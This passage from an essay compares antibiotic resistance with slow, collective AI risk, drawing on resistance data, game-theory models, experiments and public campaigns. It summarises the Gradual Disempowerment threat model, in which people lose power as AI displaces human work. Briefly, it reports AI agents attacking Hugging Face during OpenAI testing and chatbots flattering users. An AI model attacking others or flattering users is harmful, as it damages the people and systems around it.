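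Cutting antibiotic use has been followed by a fall in resistance in some cases but not in others. Finland cut its use of erythromycin and related drugs by about 40% in the early 1990s. Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues (1997), in *The Effect of Changes in the Consumption of Macrolide Antibiotics*, found that resistance to erythromycin in one group of streptococci fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996. In Britain, prescriptions of sulphonamides, an older family of drugs, fell by 97% during the 1990s. But Enne, Livermore and colleagues (2001), in *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli*, reported that the share of *E. coli* samples resistant to them at a London hospital was 40% in 1991 and 46% in 1999.

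The infection in the first section shows why resistance can fall so much more slowly than it rises. Two courses of the drug multiplied the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria by a million. If resistant bacteria leave 5% fewer descendants than susceptible ones in each generation without the drug, the ratio takes about 270 generations to return to its starting point. With a 1% disadvantage, it takes about 1,400. If a further mutation removes the disadvantage, the ratio stops falling.

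Using one drug can also maintain resistance to another. *Hospital Cross-Infection* reports that staphylococci resistant to drugs such as streptomycin and tetracycline were nearly always resistant to penicillin too. A hospital that stopped using penicillin but kept using tetracycline would therefore still have favoured penicillin-resistant bacteria.

AI has no obvious equivalent of this biology, but farming offers a closer comparison. Kirchhelle argues that antibiotics became part of the infrastructure of food production. They let farmers keep animals closer together with less labour, and farmers then built barns and supply chains that depended on them. East Germany, for example, built a site for up to 185,000 pigs and required antibiotics in the feed. A farmer whose barns depend on antibiotics can't simply stop buying them. Sweden ended the use of antibiotics to promote growth in 1986 and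 the European Union did so in 2006, so change is possible, but the EU's ban came more than fifty years after the first licences.

Dependence on AI could likewise be easy to reverse for one person and difficult for an organisation. A doctor who has lost some skill can practise without the software, and the experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps at nearly the same rate after they lost the software as before they got it. A hospital that has cut its staff because the software saves time would have to hire and train people before it could stop using it. If a whole profession had trained with AI for a generation, few people might be left who could teach others to work without it. Removing the software would then do harm immediately and bring benefits only years later, so managers would have the same reason to postpone as the farmers had.

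### A creeping crisis or a slow disaster

Some researchers think governments respond poorly to resistance because it doesn't look like a crisis. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) proposed the term "creeping crisis" for a threat whose potential to disrupt society isn't fully understood. Such a threat builds over a long time without a clear beginning or end. Smaller outbreaks reveal it, and attention rises after each one and then fades. Resistance fits this description well. Between 2016 and 2018, for instance, WHO counted 8,188 typhoid cases in an outbreak in Pakistan, 5,274 of them resistant to most of the usual drugs. Travellers carried the strain to Britain and the United States, but the outbreak didn't lead to a lasting worldwide response.

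Boin and colleagues acknowledge that the creeping crisis remains ill-defined in crisis research. One difficulty is that a problem ordinarily counts as a crisis only when people see it as one, so "creeping crisis" describes both a growing danger and a failure to pay attention to it. Another is that somebody, such as a hospital or a health ministry, is in charge of an outbreak, but nobody is in charge of the slow process behind it.

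In *Is Antimicrobial Resistance a Slowly Emerging Disaster?*, Viens and Littmann (2015) argue that resistance is a slowly emerging disaster because the conditions that could lead to a "post-antibiotic era" already exist. The disaster would be that era, in which common infections kill again. One difficulty is that a disaster is usually defined as a break from normal life with a beginning and an end, such as a flood. Resistance has no such limits, and no particular level of it marks the start of a disaster. Viens and Littmann reply that an event can take a long time to come into existence without itself lasting for a long time.

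They see practical advantages in the label, because disaster planners are used to reducing damage they can't wholly prevent and to working across borders. Planners also try to make societies more resilient, which here would mean less dependent on antibiotics, and to share the costs fairly. These aims would suit accumulative AI risk too, since Kasirzadeh's scenario is also a long weakening followed by a collapse.

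Viens and Littmann have four worries about calling antibiotic resistance a disaster. People may stop listening if experts call too many problems disasters, as some did after the 2009 swine flu pandemic proved milder than feared. The word can remind people of harsh measures such as forced isolation, and comparisons with other slow threats, such as climate change, can obscure real differences. People may decide that nothing they do will help. And governments may use a disaster to excuse conduct they would otherwise consider wrong.

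The label also implies that a disaster is coming, but the forecast to 2050 described earlier shows no collapse. Resistance could go on killing more than a million people a year without bringing about a post-antibiotic era. Viens and Littmann argue that a condition that lasts for decades becomes normal and is no longer a disaster, though they add that it may be just as urgent. Diffuse harm from AI could also level off, and people who grew up with it might not know that things had been better.

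## Antibiotics as a shared resource, and whether AI has an equivalent

Even people who understood resistance perfectly might keep overusing antibiotics, because each patient gets the full benefit of a course but bears only a tiny part of the harm. This is a social dilemma, in which each person gains from an act that leaves everyone worse off if all do it. The argument about AI includes the claim that this dilemma is one cause of the public's confusion about resistance, and the assumption that diffuse AI risk has the same structure.

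### One patient in a million

Suppose a course of antibiotics gives a patient a benefit b and has a private cost c, such as side effects. It also makes resistance slightly worse. That does a total harm d, which falls equally on the N people who may need the drug, including the patient. If she cares only about herself, she takes the drug when

b > c + d/N

but society as a whole loses when

b < c + d

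With invented values of b = 2, c = 1, d = 5 and N = 1,000,000, the patient compares a benefit of 2 with a cost of 1.000005, so she takes the drug. Society gains 2 and loses 6 from her course. If all million people take one course each, each person bears a millionth of the harm from a million courses, or 5. Each ends up with 2 − 1 − 5 = −4, compared with 0 if nobody had taken the drug.

A patient who refuses the drug on her own is worse off, because she gives up a net benefit of 1 to avoid 0.000005 of harm. Patients who agreed to refuse together would be better off only if more than 200,000 of them joined, and each would do better still by secretly taking the drug.

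### How the resistant-body belief changes the choice

A patient who thinks her own body becomes resistant may believe that all of d falls on her. She then compares 2 with 6 and refuses the drug.

| Illness (invented) | Benefit | Informed, selfish patient | Patient who thinks all the harm is hers | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuse |
| Mild bacterial infection | 2 | Takes it | Refuses | Refuse |
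| Severe bacterial infection | 8 | Takes it | Takes it | Take it |

The mistaken patient makes the best choice for society in every row, because her mistake leads her to count all the harm. A tax on each course equal to the harm it does to other people would have the same effect. If a campaign taught her that bacteria become resistant, and that most of the harm falls on others, she would have a selfish reason to start taking antibiotics for mild infections. Correcting a false belief can therefore remove a reason for restraint.

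This follows from the model, but researchers haven't observed it, and it could fail in practice. It requires the patient to think that a single course does her serious harm, whereas many people who hold the belief think only heavy users need to worry. Correcting the belief also gives her a new reason to refuse the drug, because she learns that her use can hurt other people. If she weighs harm to others at a fraction a of harm to herself, she takes the drug when 2 is greater than about 1 + 5a, or when a is below 0.2. An informed patient who cares about strangers at least a fifth as much as about herself would still refuse. That's a lot to ask of someone with a painful infection, though many people act from a sense of duty without weighing harms and benefits.

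### The doctor's version

Patients in many countries need a prescription for antibiotics, so doctors face a version of the same choice. Colman, Krockow and colleagues (2019) analysed it in *Medical prescribing and antibiotic resistance* using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

In the model, doctors see patients who may have a bacterial infection, can't be sure which ones do, and want only the best outcome for their own patients. The drug works perfectly when almost none of these patients receive it, and its effectiveness falls steadily to zero as the share receiving it rises to 100%. Each patient has a bacterial infection with probability φ, and a share q of patients get antibiotics. If an untreated infected patient's risk of serious illness is set to 1, the average risk is φ for patients without antibiotics and φq for patients with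 them, so the average over all patients is φ(1 − q + q²).

The table applies these formulas to φ = 0.5.

| Share of patients who get antibiotics | Risk with antibiotics | Risk without | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.406 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.406 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A doctor's own patient is better off with antibiotics in every row but the last, whatever other doctors do. So doctors keep prescribing more until every patient gets a drug that no longer works, and patients are as ill as if antibiotics didn't exist. Patients would be best off if half of them got the drug. Colman and colleagues also modelled how prescribing habits change as doctors move towards whichever choice has served their patients better. In this model, prescribing rises from any starting point above zero, and it rises fastest when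 a third of patients already get antibiotics.

Colman and colleagues say they have proved that prescribing is a tragedy of the commons, a social dilemma in which users ruin a shared resource. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that universal prescribing makes the drug useless. If the risk with antibiotics instead rises only to kφ when everyone gets them, where k is less than 1, the average risk is φ(1 − q + kq²), which is lowest at q = 1/(2k). When k is 0.5 or less, the best policy is to treat everybody, and doctors who think only of their own patients will do exactly that, as Colman and colleagues acknowledge. There is therefore a tragedy only if universal prescribing would destroy more than half of the drug's power to prevent illness.

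The model also predicts that prescribing will keep rising, but antibiotic consumption in the UK has fallen in recent years. Either doctors care about more than their own patients, or rules and incentives have changed what is best for them. Colman and colleagues recommend changing the incentives, for example through local agreements that reward careful prescribing and damage the reputation of doctors who break them.

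Experts disagree about how often antibiotic use leads to a tragedy of the commons. Colman and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of 1,530 infectious-disease professionals in which 96% believed that over-prescription could lead to one. But the survey, *Antibiotic Use as a Tragedy of the Commons*, reports that slightly fewer than half thought antibiotic use typically does, and that mathematical models had rarely produced that result.

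### What moved people to hold back

The models are based on the assumption that people are selfish. Böhm, Holtmann-Klenner and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral determinants of antibiotic resistance*, tested how selfishly people behave by having 272 students at a German university play a game for money. In each of 10 rounds, two players had 60 seconds to repeat a dull task on a screen, earning €0.20 each time they completed it. Each player fell ill in every round, with five mild illnesses that took away 50 of the 60 seconds and five severe ones that took away all 60. A medicine restored all the lost time, but it stopped working after the pair had used it 10 times in total.

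The two players would do best as a pair if they saved the medicine for severe illness, but each could earn more by taking it every time. The table gives the expected working time for the player in the left-hand column.

| Player's strategy | Partner saves the medicine | Partner always takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Saves it for severe illness | 350 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Always takes it | 417 seconds | 325 seconds |

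Almost everyone took the medicine for severe illness. For mild illness, players who couldn't see what their partner did took it 54% of the time. When each could see the other's illness and decision after every round, this fell to 36%. So people were less selfish than they are in the models, even with anonymous strangers. But they still overused the medicine, although the instructions had explained what overuse would do.

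The players seem to have held back partly because they expected the same in return. They were more likely to take the medicine if their partner had taken it in the previous round. Players who generally trusted others used less of it for mild illness, though the evidence for this is weaker. A measure of how much players cared about other people's earnings didn't predict their choices. Being observed may also have mattered, because players who knew their partner would see their decision used less medicine for mild illness even in the first round, before they had seen any of their partner's decisions.

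It is unclear how much of this would apply to real antibiotics. Players in a two-person game can reciprocate restraint because they notice it, but nobody notices when one person in a million refuses a prescription. The dilemma is also weaker in small groups. With the invented numbers above, a selfish patient in a group of four would refuse the drug for a mild infection, because her share of the harm would be 1.25 and the net benefit only 1.

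A newer experiment comes closer to a large group. In *Willful ignorance in the context of antibiotic prescribing*, Schneider, Sirota and colleagues (2026) gave 698 doctors and nurses in the UK and the United States an imaginary patient with an infection. Prescribing antibiotics at once earned the professional £7, while waiting earned £5. If the infection was probably not bacterial, prescribing at once left the patient with £1 instead of £5. Of the professionals told this from the start, 24% prescribed at once. Others could click to find out, for free, which choice was better for the patient, but 34% of them didn't look. Of those who didn't look, 57% prescribed at once. Some of them may have been cautious rather than selfish, since they knew there was an even chance that antibiotics would be better for the patient.

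About a year later, 150 of the same people played again, but now each immediate prescription also cost every player £0.02. If all the professionals prescribed immediately, everyone would lose £3, more than the £2 each gained from prescribing. An individual professional was still £1.98 better off prescribing immediately than not. Yet only 24% of those who didn't look now did so, and the most common reason people gave was responsibility to society.

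Schneider and colleagues conclude that making the collective cost visible reduces overprescribing. This is plausible, but no comparison group played the second time without the extra cost. Among returning players with full information, 88% held back both times, so the reminder made no difference to them. In the other group, more people skipped the information the second time, perhaps because they had already decided to wait. That would lower the prescribing rate among people who didn't look, even if nobody had changed their mind.

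People in interviews often accept the principle of restraint. Wojcik, Afseth and colleagues (2024), in *Patient and public understanding of antimicrobial resistance*, reviewed 12 interview and focus group studies from rich countries and found strong support for putting society's needs first, although many participants also left the problem to experts. Swedish participants talked about the shrinking supply of effective antibiotics as a matter of justice. According to *Socio-cultural determinants of antibiotic resistance*, Greek participants were more sceptical and doubted that individual effort would achieve much while institutions neglected their own responsibilities. Their doubt is reasonable in a social dilemma, where holding back helps only if enough others do it too.

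### Where the label doesn't fit

Many courses of antibiotics involve no dilemma because they don't help the patient. *Who says what to whom through what channel* cites an estimate that one in three outpatient antibiotic prescriptions in the United States is inappropriate for the patient's condition. For someone with a cold, an antibiotic has drawbacks but no benefit, so even a selfish patient should refuse it.

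Sievert, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Using a decision support tool to reduce inappropriate antibiotic use*, built this distinction into a game about an ear infection. Players lose 4 points a round to an untreated infection and 0.2 points a round to the side effects of antibiotics. Antibiotics stop the larger loss if the infection is bacterial but do nothing if it is viral. All 663 UK adults in the study had the viral version, but they weren't told this and had to work it out from their symptoms. Those who took antibiotics lost money and made resistance worse for everyone. A WHO leaflet reduced this waste a little, so information can help here even if people stay just as selfish.

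However, the patient may believe there is a benefit. *Health Games* (Böhm, Betsch and colleagues, 2026), the final report on a ten-year research project, describes a study in which people wrongly credited their recovery to the antibiotic and expected one again for a later, unrelated illness. A patient like this thinks b is 2 when it is 0, so she wrongly sees a conflict between her health and everyone else's.

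The model also spreads the harm too evenly. People who have recently taken antibiotics are more likely to carry resistant bacteria, and the drugs can disturb useful gut bacteria. If 20% or more of the harm from resistance fell on the person who took the course, a mild infection would no longer pose a dilemma, because the harm to her would be at least as large as her benefit of 2. Nobody has measured this share, but an accurate warning about the risk to oneself could replace some of the selfish caution that the false belief produces.

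Other users may bear less of the harm than the model assumes. *When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?* counts overuse as a tragedy of the commons only if limits on use would benefit everybody. An 80-year-old who takes an antibiotic today may not live to see the resistance it causes, so a limit might benefit people not yet born at her expense. *Health Games* reports that players overused the medicine more when the instructions described resistance as a conflict between generations, and less when researchers encouraged them to feel empathy for future people.

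So antibiotic use is partly a social dilemma, partly a mistake about what helps, and partly a way of passing harm to people who had no say. The argument about AI requires that the dilemma cause the public's misunderstanding, and none of this shows that it does. It could do so by leaving people with no selfish reason to find out how harmful resistance is. In the model, the drug is worth taking for the invented patient with a mild infection whether d is 5 or 500,000, because her own share of the harm is at most 0.5. This may be why many people never learn about resistance, but it can't explain why so many believe that the body becomes resistant, since that belief gives them a personal reason to find out more.

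### What AI might use up

With antibiotics, the commons is the drug's effectiveness. AI has several possible counterparts, and they fit the pattern to different degrees.

One possible equivalent is reliable public information. A restaurant that posts 50 AI-written reviews of itself gains customers, but readers come to trust all reviews a little less, including the honest ones. The restaurant bears only a small part of that loss, just as a patient who takes antibiotics for a mild infection bears only a small part of the harm from resistance. However, the restaurant is cheating, while the patient usually means no harm. Another difference is that AI may help people detect fake reviews, whereas antibiotics can't restore their own effectiveness.

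Human skill is only partly a shared resource. A doctor who relies on software and gets worse at spotting growths harms her patients and perhaps her career, but she doesn't make other doctors worse. The shared part is the supply of trained people. Suppose 100 law firms recruit from the same pool of experienced lawyers. A firm that gives a junior's work to AI saves £50,000 in training, but the profession later loses £200,000 because it is short of a good lawyer. The firm's share of that loss is only £2,000, so it stops training juniors. If every firm does the same, there will be no experienced lawyers left to recruit.

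The largest candidate for an equivalent shared resource is society's need for human work and consent. Employers have to pay people, and governments have to keep them reasonably content, partly because neither can function without them. Each employer that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings, while people in general become slightly less necessary.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in six steps that this loss could end in catastrophe even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI system plots to seize power.

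1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them this way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
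5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to lobby for laws that help them replace more.
6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might even be unable to meet their basic needs.

The economy is the clearest example. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers. People can buy coffee because someone needs their work and pays them for it. If AI did the work, the money would go mainly to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would have less reason to supply what ordinary people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

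Competition pushes employers in this direction even if they would rather keep people in charge. A firm that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. AI systems are also easier to copy than trained workers, and using them involves fewer rules and taxes. As people expect more automation, they invest less in learning the skills that AI may soon replace, which makes automation even more attractive.

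Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on payments from the state, but control a shrinking part of a booming economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities in a rich world because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could be hard to recognise while it was happening, since incomes might be rising.

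Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may differ from earlier technologies, which have displaced workers for centuries while most people became better off. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. AI may eventually compete with people at almost all mental work, leaving displaced workers with nowhere to move. They add that even if people noticed this happening, they would have less power to stop it, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments.

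These replies make a stronger case that people would lose bargaining power than that they would lose everything. Pensioners do no paid work, yet in many countries they have secure incomes and governments court their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so this protection still depends on a society that needs people. As they point out, nobody has seen a society that doesn't, so there is no direct evidence for or against the most important step, from being unnecessary to being powerless. Countries that depend on oil revenue are an imperfect test, and the results are mixed. Saudi Arabia's government has never had to win a national election, whereas Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore matter a great deal, especially if a country has them before its government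 stops needing its citizens' work.

Gradual disempowerment resembles antibiotic resistance in that sensible individual choices could add up to a result nobody wants. The two differ in who bears the harm. A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic may someday need the drug to work, but an employer that replaces a worker with AI may lose very little, at least until its customers can no longer afford what it sells.

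### A few developers and billions of users

The two problems differ most in how many people make the important decisions. Billions of people use antibiotics, and no single user noticeably affects resistance. Billions may also use AI, but only a few firms build the most capable systems. One of these firms can change overnight how its chatbot responds to every user, whereas no drug company can change how bacteria respond to its antibiotic.

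A small number of firms should find it easier to reach an agreement than a million patients would, because each can watch what the others do. But the firms may lack the selfish reason for restraint that the group of four patients has, where the people who decide are also the people who suffer. If four firms build AI and the harm falls on a million people outside them, each firm can ignore almost all of it. That situation resembles a few factories polluting a river more than it resembles a commons, and the usual remedy is to regulate the factories rather than educate everyone who drinks the water.

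How far the comparison holds therefore depends on whether the harm comes from using AI or from developing it. Fake reviews, lost skills and replaced workers are harms from use. They could get worse even if no firm ever built another model, because they depend on what millions of people and organisations do with existing models. But the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was testing them, so restraint by customers would not have prevented that harm.

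Some harms belong to both groups because their effects are diffuse but people could trace their cause to one company's decisions. If a chatbot flatters its users and they slowly become worse at handling disagreement, the harm builds up over millions of conversations, but the developer chose how to train the chatbot and can retrain it.

Premise 3 of the argument about AI is therefore right that many harms from use are collectively produced, but it doesn't hold for harms from development. This affects what counts as a misperception. A patient who thinks resistance is a problem only for people who overuse antibiotics is mistaken, but someone who thinks AI companies, rather than ordinary users, are responsible for dealing with AI risk may be largely right.

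## Whether better public understanding reduces resistance

Health agencies try to correct public misunderstanding because they consider it one of the causes of resistance. The first objective of WHO's 2015 global action plan is to improve awareness and understanding of antimicrobial resistance. This approach relies on campaigns teaching people about antibiotics, people who know more taking fewer of them, total use falling as a result, and resistance falling too. If every step happens, the mistakes that surveys have found are probably causing deaths, but if one fails, the public could stay wrong about resistance without making it much worse.

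A campaign can fail to reach people, fail to teach those it reaches, or fail to change what they do, and these losses multiply. In an invented example, a campaign reaches 60% of the population, a quarter of those people learn something, and a third of those who learn something halve their use of antibiotics. Only 5% of the population then halves its use, and total use falls by 2.5%. Use has fallen much further than that after some campaigns, so either they taught people unusually well or something else also reduced use.

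### From campaigns to knowledge

England's campaigns have had mixed results. *The English antibiotic awareness campaigns* (McNulty, Nichols and colleagues, 2010) found little evidence that the 2008 campaigns were effective. It recommended checking how visible future materials were, so perhaps few people had noticed the earlier ones. A later campaign, Keep Antibiotics Working, used several media and also tried to make GPs more confident about refusing antibiotics. CIDRAP's *Study shows antibiotic awareness campaign in England met key goals* reports that knowledge and attitudes improved between interviews conducted before and after that campaign.

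The belief that people's bodies become resistant to antibiotics may be especially hard to correct. One Australian campaign message was "Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, not people". Yet some of the 99 people in Melbourne whom Davis, Lohm and colleagues (2020) interviewed for *‘Willy nilly’ doctors, bad patients, and resistant bodies in general public explanations* still explained resistance as the body getting used to the drug. Interviewees also tended to assume that warnings about overuse applied to doctors and other patients, not to themselves, so someone can agree with a campaign's message and still see no reason to change.

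*The Consequences of AMR Education and Awareness Raising* (Haenssgen, Xayavong and colleagues, 2018) shows in more detail how a lesson can go wrong. The researchers ran a half-day session for about 30 people in each of two villages in Laos. In one game, players passed around a "germ" that evolved whenever somebody answered a question about medicines incorrectly. The researchers surveyed nearly every adult in the villages before and after the session. They compared 58 participants with 208 people who had only talked about the session and 864 who had neither attended nor talked about it.

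Recognition of *due yah*, the technical Lao term for drug resistance, rose from 27.6% to 91.4% among session participants. It also rose from 36.2% to 58.8% among people with no exposure to the session, perhaps because the survey had introduced them to the term. But the share of participants who explained the term by referring to antibiotics or germs rose only from 1.7% to 3.5%, or from one person to two in a group of 58.

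The share of participants who explained *due yah* as *lueng yah*, an everyday expression for becoming used to a medicine, rose by 29 percentage points, the largest increase for any explanation. Some participants may therefore have learned a technical name for the belief that the body becomes resistant. If a survey had asked only whether people had heard of drug resistance, the session would have looked very successful.

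Campaign slogans can also change meaning in translation. Haenssgen, Charoenboon and colleagues (2019), in *Antibiotic knowledge, attitudes and practices*, surveyed 2,141 adults in rural Thailand and Laos. In the Lao province, about a fifth of those who recognised *due yah* ("drug resistance") thought it meant a patient who stubbornly refuses medicine. They might understand a campaign against "drug resistance" as advice to take more medicine.

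### Whether people who know more use fewer antibiotics

People who know more about antibiotics don't reliably use them more carefully. In *Don't wear me out*, McNulty, Boyle and colleagues (2007) analysed a 2003 survey of 7,120 randomly selected British adults (a 65% response rate) and found no simple relationship between knowledge and use. A companion article, *The public's attitudes to and compliance with antibiotics*, reports that people who knew more about antibiotics were no less likely to have received a prescription for them. They were more likely to finish a course, but also more likely to keep leftover antibiotics and to medicate themselves.

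Knowledge could still reduce antibiotic use even if people who know more about antibiotics take more of them, because illness may explain both. Someone with a chronic chest disease gets many prescriptions and has many chances to ask doctors about antibiotics. She may know more and take more than her healthy neighbour, yet still use fewer antibiotics than she would have without that knowledge.

Other studies do find the expected relationship. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The impacts of knowledge and attitude on behavior of antibiotic use*, surveyed 815 people at health centres in Chongqing, China, and found that those who knew more reported better behaviour before, during and after taking antibiotics. However, everyone in the study had taken antibiotics for a cold in the past six months, so it can't show whether knowledge stops people from doing that. Some of its measures of behaviour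 are closer to opinions, such as whether a person finds that antibiotics have side effects.

The Thai and Lao surveys suggest one way good advice could increase antibiotic use. People who said they wouldn't buy antibiotics over the counter got more of them from public clinics and hospitals. Counting medicines that might have been antibiotics, the difference was 0.12 uses per illness in the Thai province and 0.53 in the Lao one. Villagers who have learned to avoid the corner shop may go to a clinic instead, and the clinic may give them an antibiotic anyway. But Lao villagers who knew that resistance can spread used 0.25 fewer possible antibiotics per illness from informal sources such as grocery shops.

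Neither result is very secure. The researchers tested six kinds of knowledge or attitude against 12 measures of antibiotic use, which gives 72 results. Eight were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four. The measures also overlap, so the eight aren't independent. Still, the results vary widely in direction and size, which makes it unlikely that knowledge has a strong and consistent effect in these villages.

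The educational session in Laos could have provided better evidence because the team knew who had taken part, but participants reported only 18 illnesses before it and 12 afterwards, too few to show a change in antibiotic use. A later article on the wider project, *New impulses from international development for more comprehensive and balanced public engagement*, suggests that social ties mattered more than the exchange of knowledge. Patients who involved someone else when they were ill, for instance to drive them to hospital, seemed to follow WHO's recommendations more closely.

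### What happened after the French campaign

Studies that follow whole populations are more encouraging. *Systematic review of public-targeted communication interventions to improve antibiotic use* (Cross, Tolfree and Kipping, 2017) was limited to studies that had a control group or tracked a trend before and after a campaign. Of the 14 it included, 12 measured prescribing. Prescribing fell by more than 14% after most of the campaigns on respiratory infections, and the largest fall was about 30%. But most of the campaigns also targeted clinicians, and it was unclear how long the reductions would last.

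The French campaign is among the largest and best documented. France had the highest antibiotic use in Europe when its national health insurer launched "Antibiotics are not automatic" in 2002. The insurer repeated the campaign every winter, focusing on viral infections in young children. *Significant Reduction of Antibiotic Use in the Community after a Nationwide Campaign* (Sabuncu, David and colleagues, 2009) analysed 453 million prescriptions from July 2000 to March 2007, using the period before the campaign to predict what winter prescribing would have been without it.

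| Winter | Under 6 | Ages 6–15 | Over 15 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | −1.2% | −5.2% | −12.5% | −9.8% |
| 2004–05 | −14.9% | −26.1% | −13.4% | −16.9% |
| 2006–07 | −30.1% | −35.8% | −20.5% | −27.0% |

By 2006–07, winter antibiotic prescriptions had fallen by 26.5% (range 19.6% to 33.5%), after adjusting for differences in flu-like illness between winters. Without that adjustment, they fell slightly less, from 72.4 to 56.6 per 100 people. The exception was quinolones, a less common group of antibiotics, whose use rose by 12.8%.

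There was no control group, so the figures can't prove that the campaign caused the fall. Antibiotic use also fell in some European countries without major campaigns, and drug companies probably promoted antibiotics less because they had few new ones to sell. However, Sabuncu and colleagues found no clear fall in summer, when the campaign wasn't running. The link between flu-like illness and antibiotic prescriptions also weakened by 45%. Both results would be expected if doctors were prescribing fewer antibiotics for viral infections.

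The French results don't show that the public's knowledge was responsible, because the programme also worked directly on doctors. It sent educators to visit many of them individually and promoted a rapid test for whether streptococcal bacteria are causing a sore throat. *Antibiotics Are Not Automatic Anymore*, a commentary by Huttner and Harbarth (2009), points out that the study didn't measure awareness of the campaign or changes in anyone's knowledge. It also notes that campaigns in Greece, Spain, England and Australia failed to show a major effect on prescribing, while Sweden reduced antibiotic use without a public campaign.

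Figures on French children suggest that both parents and doctors changed their behaviour. According to *Assessment of global antimicrobial resistance campaigns conducted to improve public awareness*, one study found that GP consultations fell from 14.1 million in 2001 to 10.4 million in 2010. The share ending in an antibiotic prescription fell from 20–26% in the early years to about 14% later. If the starting share was 23%, fewer visits alone would have reduced prescriptions by about 26%, and less prescribing per visit alone by about 39%, for a combined fall of 55%. Parents may have learned to wait before calling the doctor, though visits can also fall for other reasons.

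The campaign doesn't seem to have depended on people understanding resistance. Its slogan was about when to use antibiotics and didn't mention resistance. In 2024, more than twenty years after the campaign began, 41% of adults in the French survey described earlier said they had never heard of antibiotic resistance. People can stop expecting antibiotics for a cold because they know the drugs don't work on colds, even if they know nothing about how bacteria become resistant.

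Resistance fell in France as well. Between 2001 and 2006, the share of pneumococci (bacteria that often cause pneumonia) resistant to penicillin fell from 47% to 32%, and the share resistant to macrolides, another group of antibiotics, fell from 49% to 36%. But in 2002 France also licensed a vaccine against some types of pneumococcus. Sabuncu and colleagues say that the vaccine came into wide use only at the end of 2006, so it would have had little time to contribute to the fall. Huttner and Harbarth still consider its effect hard to separate from the campaign's.

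### Changing what doctors and farmers do

If misperception causes harm mainly through unnecessary prescriptions, a health service can also reduce that harm by influencing prescribers. A randomised trial in England compared this approach with informing the public (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016, *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics in general practice*). It included 1,581 GP practices whose prescribing was in the top fifth for their area. England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to the GPs in a randomly chosen half of these practices to say that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices nearby.

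Over the next six months, pharmacies dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients at the practices that received the letter and 131.3 at the others. The difference of 3.3% came to about 73,000 items. In a second part of the trial, the team sent randomly chosen practices leaflets and posters encouraging patients to use fewer antibiotics. These had no significant effect.

The letter's effect was much smaller than the fall in France, but the trial provides far better evidence of cause. The trial was also limited to heavy prescribers. If they wrote a quarter of England's antibiotic prescriptions, sending the letter to all of them would cut national use by less than 1%. The leaflets' failure shows that putting information in a waiting room may achieve little, although McNulty, Nichols and colleagues had recommended that approach in 2010. It doesn't rule out an effect from years of television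 advertising.

The trial measured dispensing, not resistance, and even a strong effect on dispensing might have left resistance unchanged. The effect of cutting antibiotic use depends on the drug and the bacterium, as it did when Finland cut erythromycin use and Britain cut sulphonamide use. *Antimicrobial Stewardship* describes a study of a nationwide restriction on ciprofloxacin, a quinolone. The share of *E. coli* from urine samples that quinolones no longer reliably killed fell from an average of 12% before the restriction to 9% during it. The improvement disappeared immediately when use rose again.

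Limits on farm use can have larger effects. China had used thousands of tonnes of colistin, a last-resort antibiotic in human medicine, to make animals grow faster. After researchers found a colistin-resistance gene that bacteria can pass to one another, the government banned this use from 2017. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) reported in *Changes in colistin resistance and mcr-1 abundance in Escherichia coli of animal and human origins* that production of the drug fell by about 90% between 2015 and 2018. The share of *E. coli* from pigs that was resistant to colistin fell from 34% to 5%. Among people tested, the share carrying *E. coli* with the gene fell from 14% in 2016 to 6% in 2019.

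This is also before-and-after evidence, but so steep a fall would be hard to explain without the ban. The ban also didn't depend on pig farmers' customers knowing what colistin was. Britain's 1971 restrictions show that a farm rule can fail if vets can prescribe around it, so a rule's success may depend on how much it reduces total antibiotic use.

The effect of requiring prescriptions for antibiotics is harder to measure. Britain introduced this requirement in 1947, before penicillin was on general sale, so there is no earlier period of open sale for comparison. Such a rule also has little effect if pharmacies can ignore it or doctors prescribe whatever patients request.

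International policy now relies heavily on governments and health services. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration that aims to cut deaths associated with bacterial AMR by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019. It also aims for at least 70% of the antibiotics used in human health to come from WHO's "Access" group, which are less likely to promote resistance. Governments promised to try to reduce antibiotic use in farming "meaningfully" but set no figure. They also called for an independent scientific panel in 2025 and an updated global action plan by 2026.

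The declaration isn't legally binding, and its main target is less demanding than it may sound. The latest estimate for 2021, 4.71 million deaths, was already about 5% below the 2019 baseline, although the pandemic made 2021 an unusual year. Deaths can also fall because hospitals prevent more infections, even as the remaining bacteria become more resistant. A country could therefore help meet the target without preserving any antibiotic's effectiveness.

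### When public understanding is still needed

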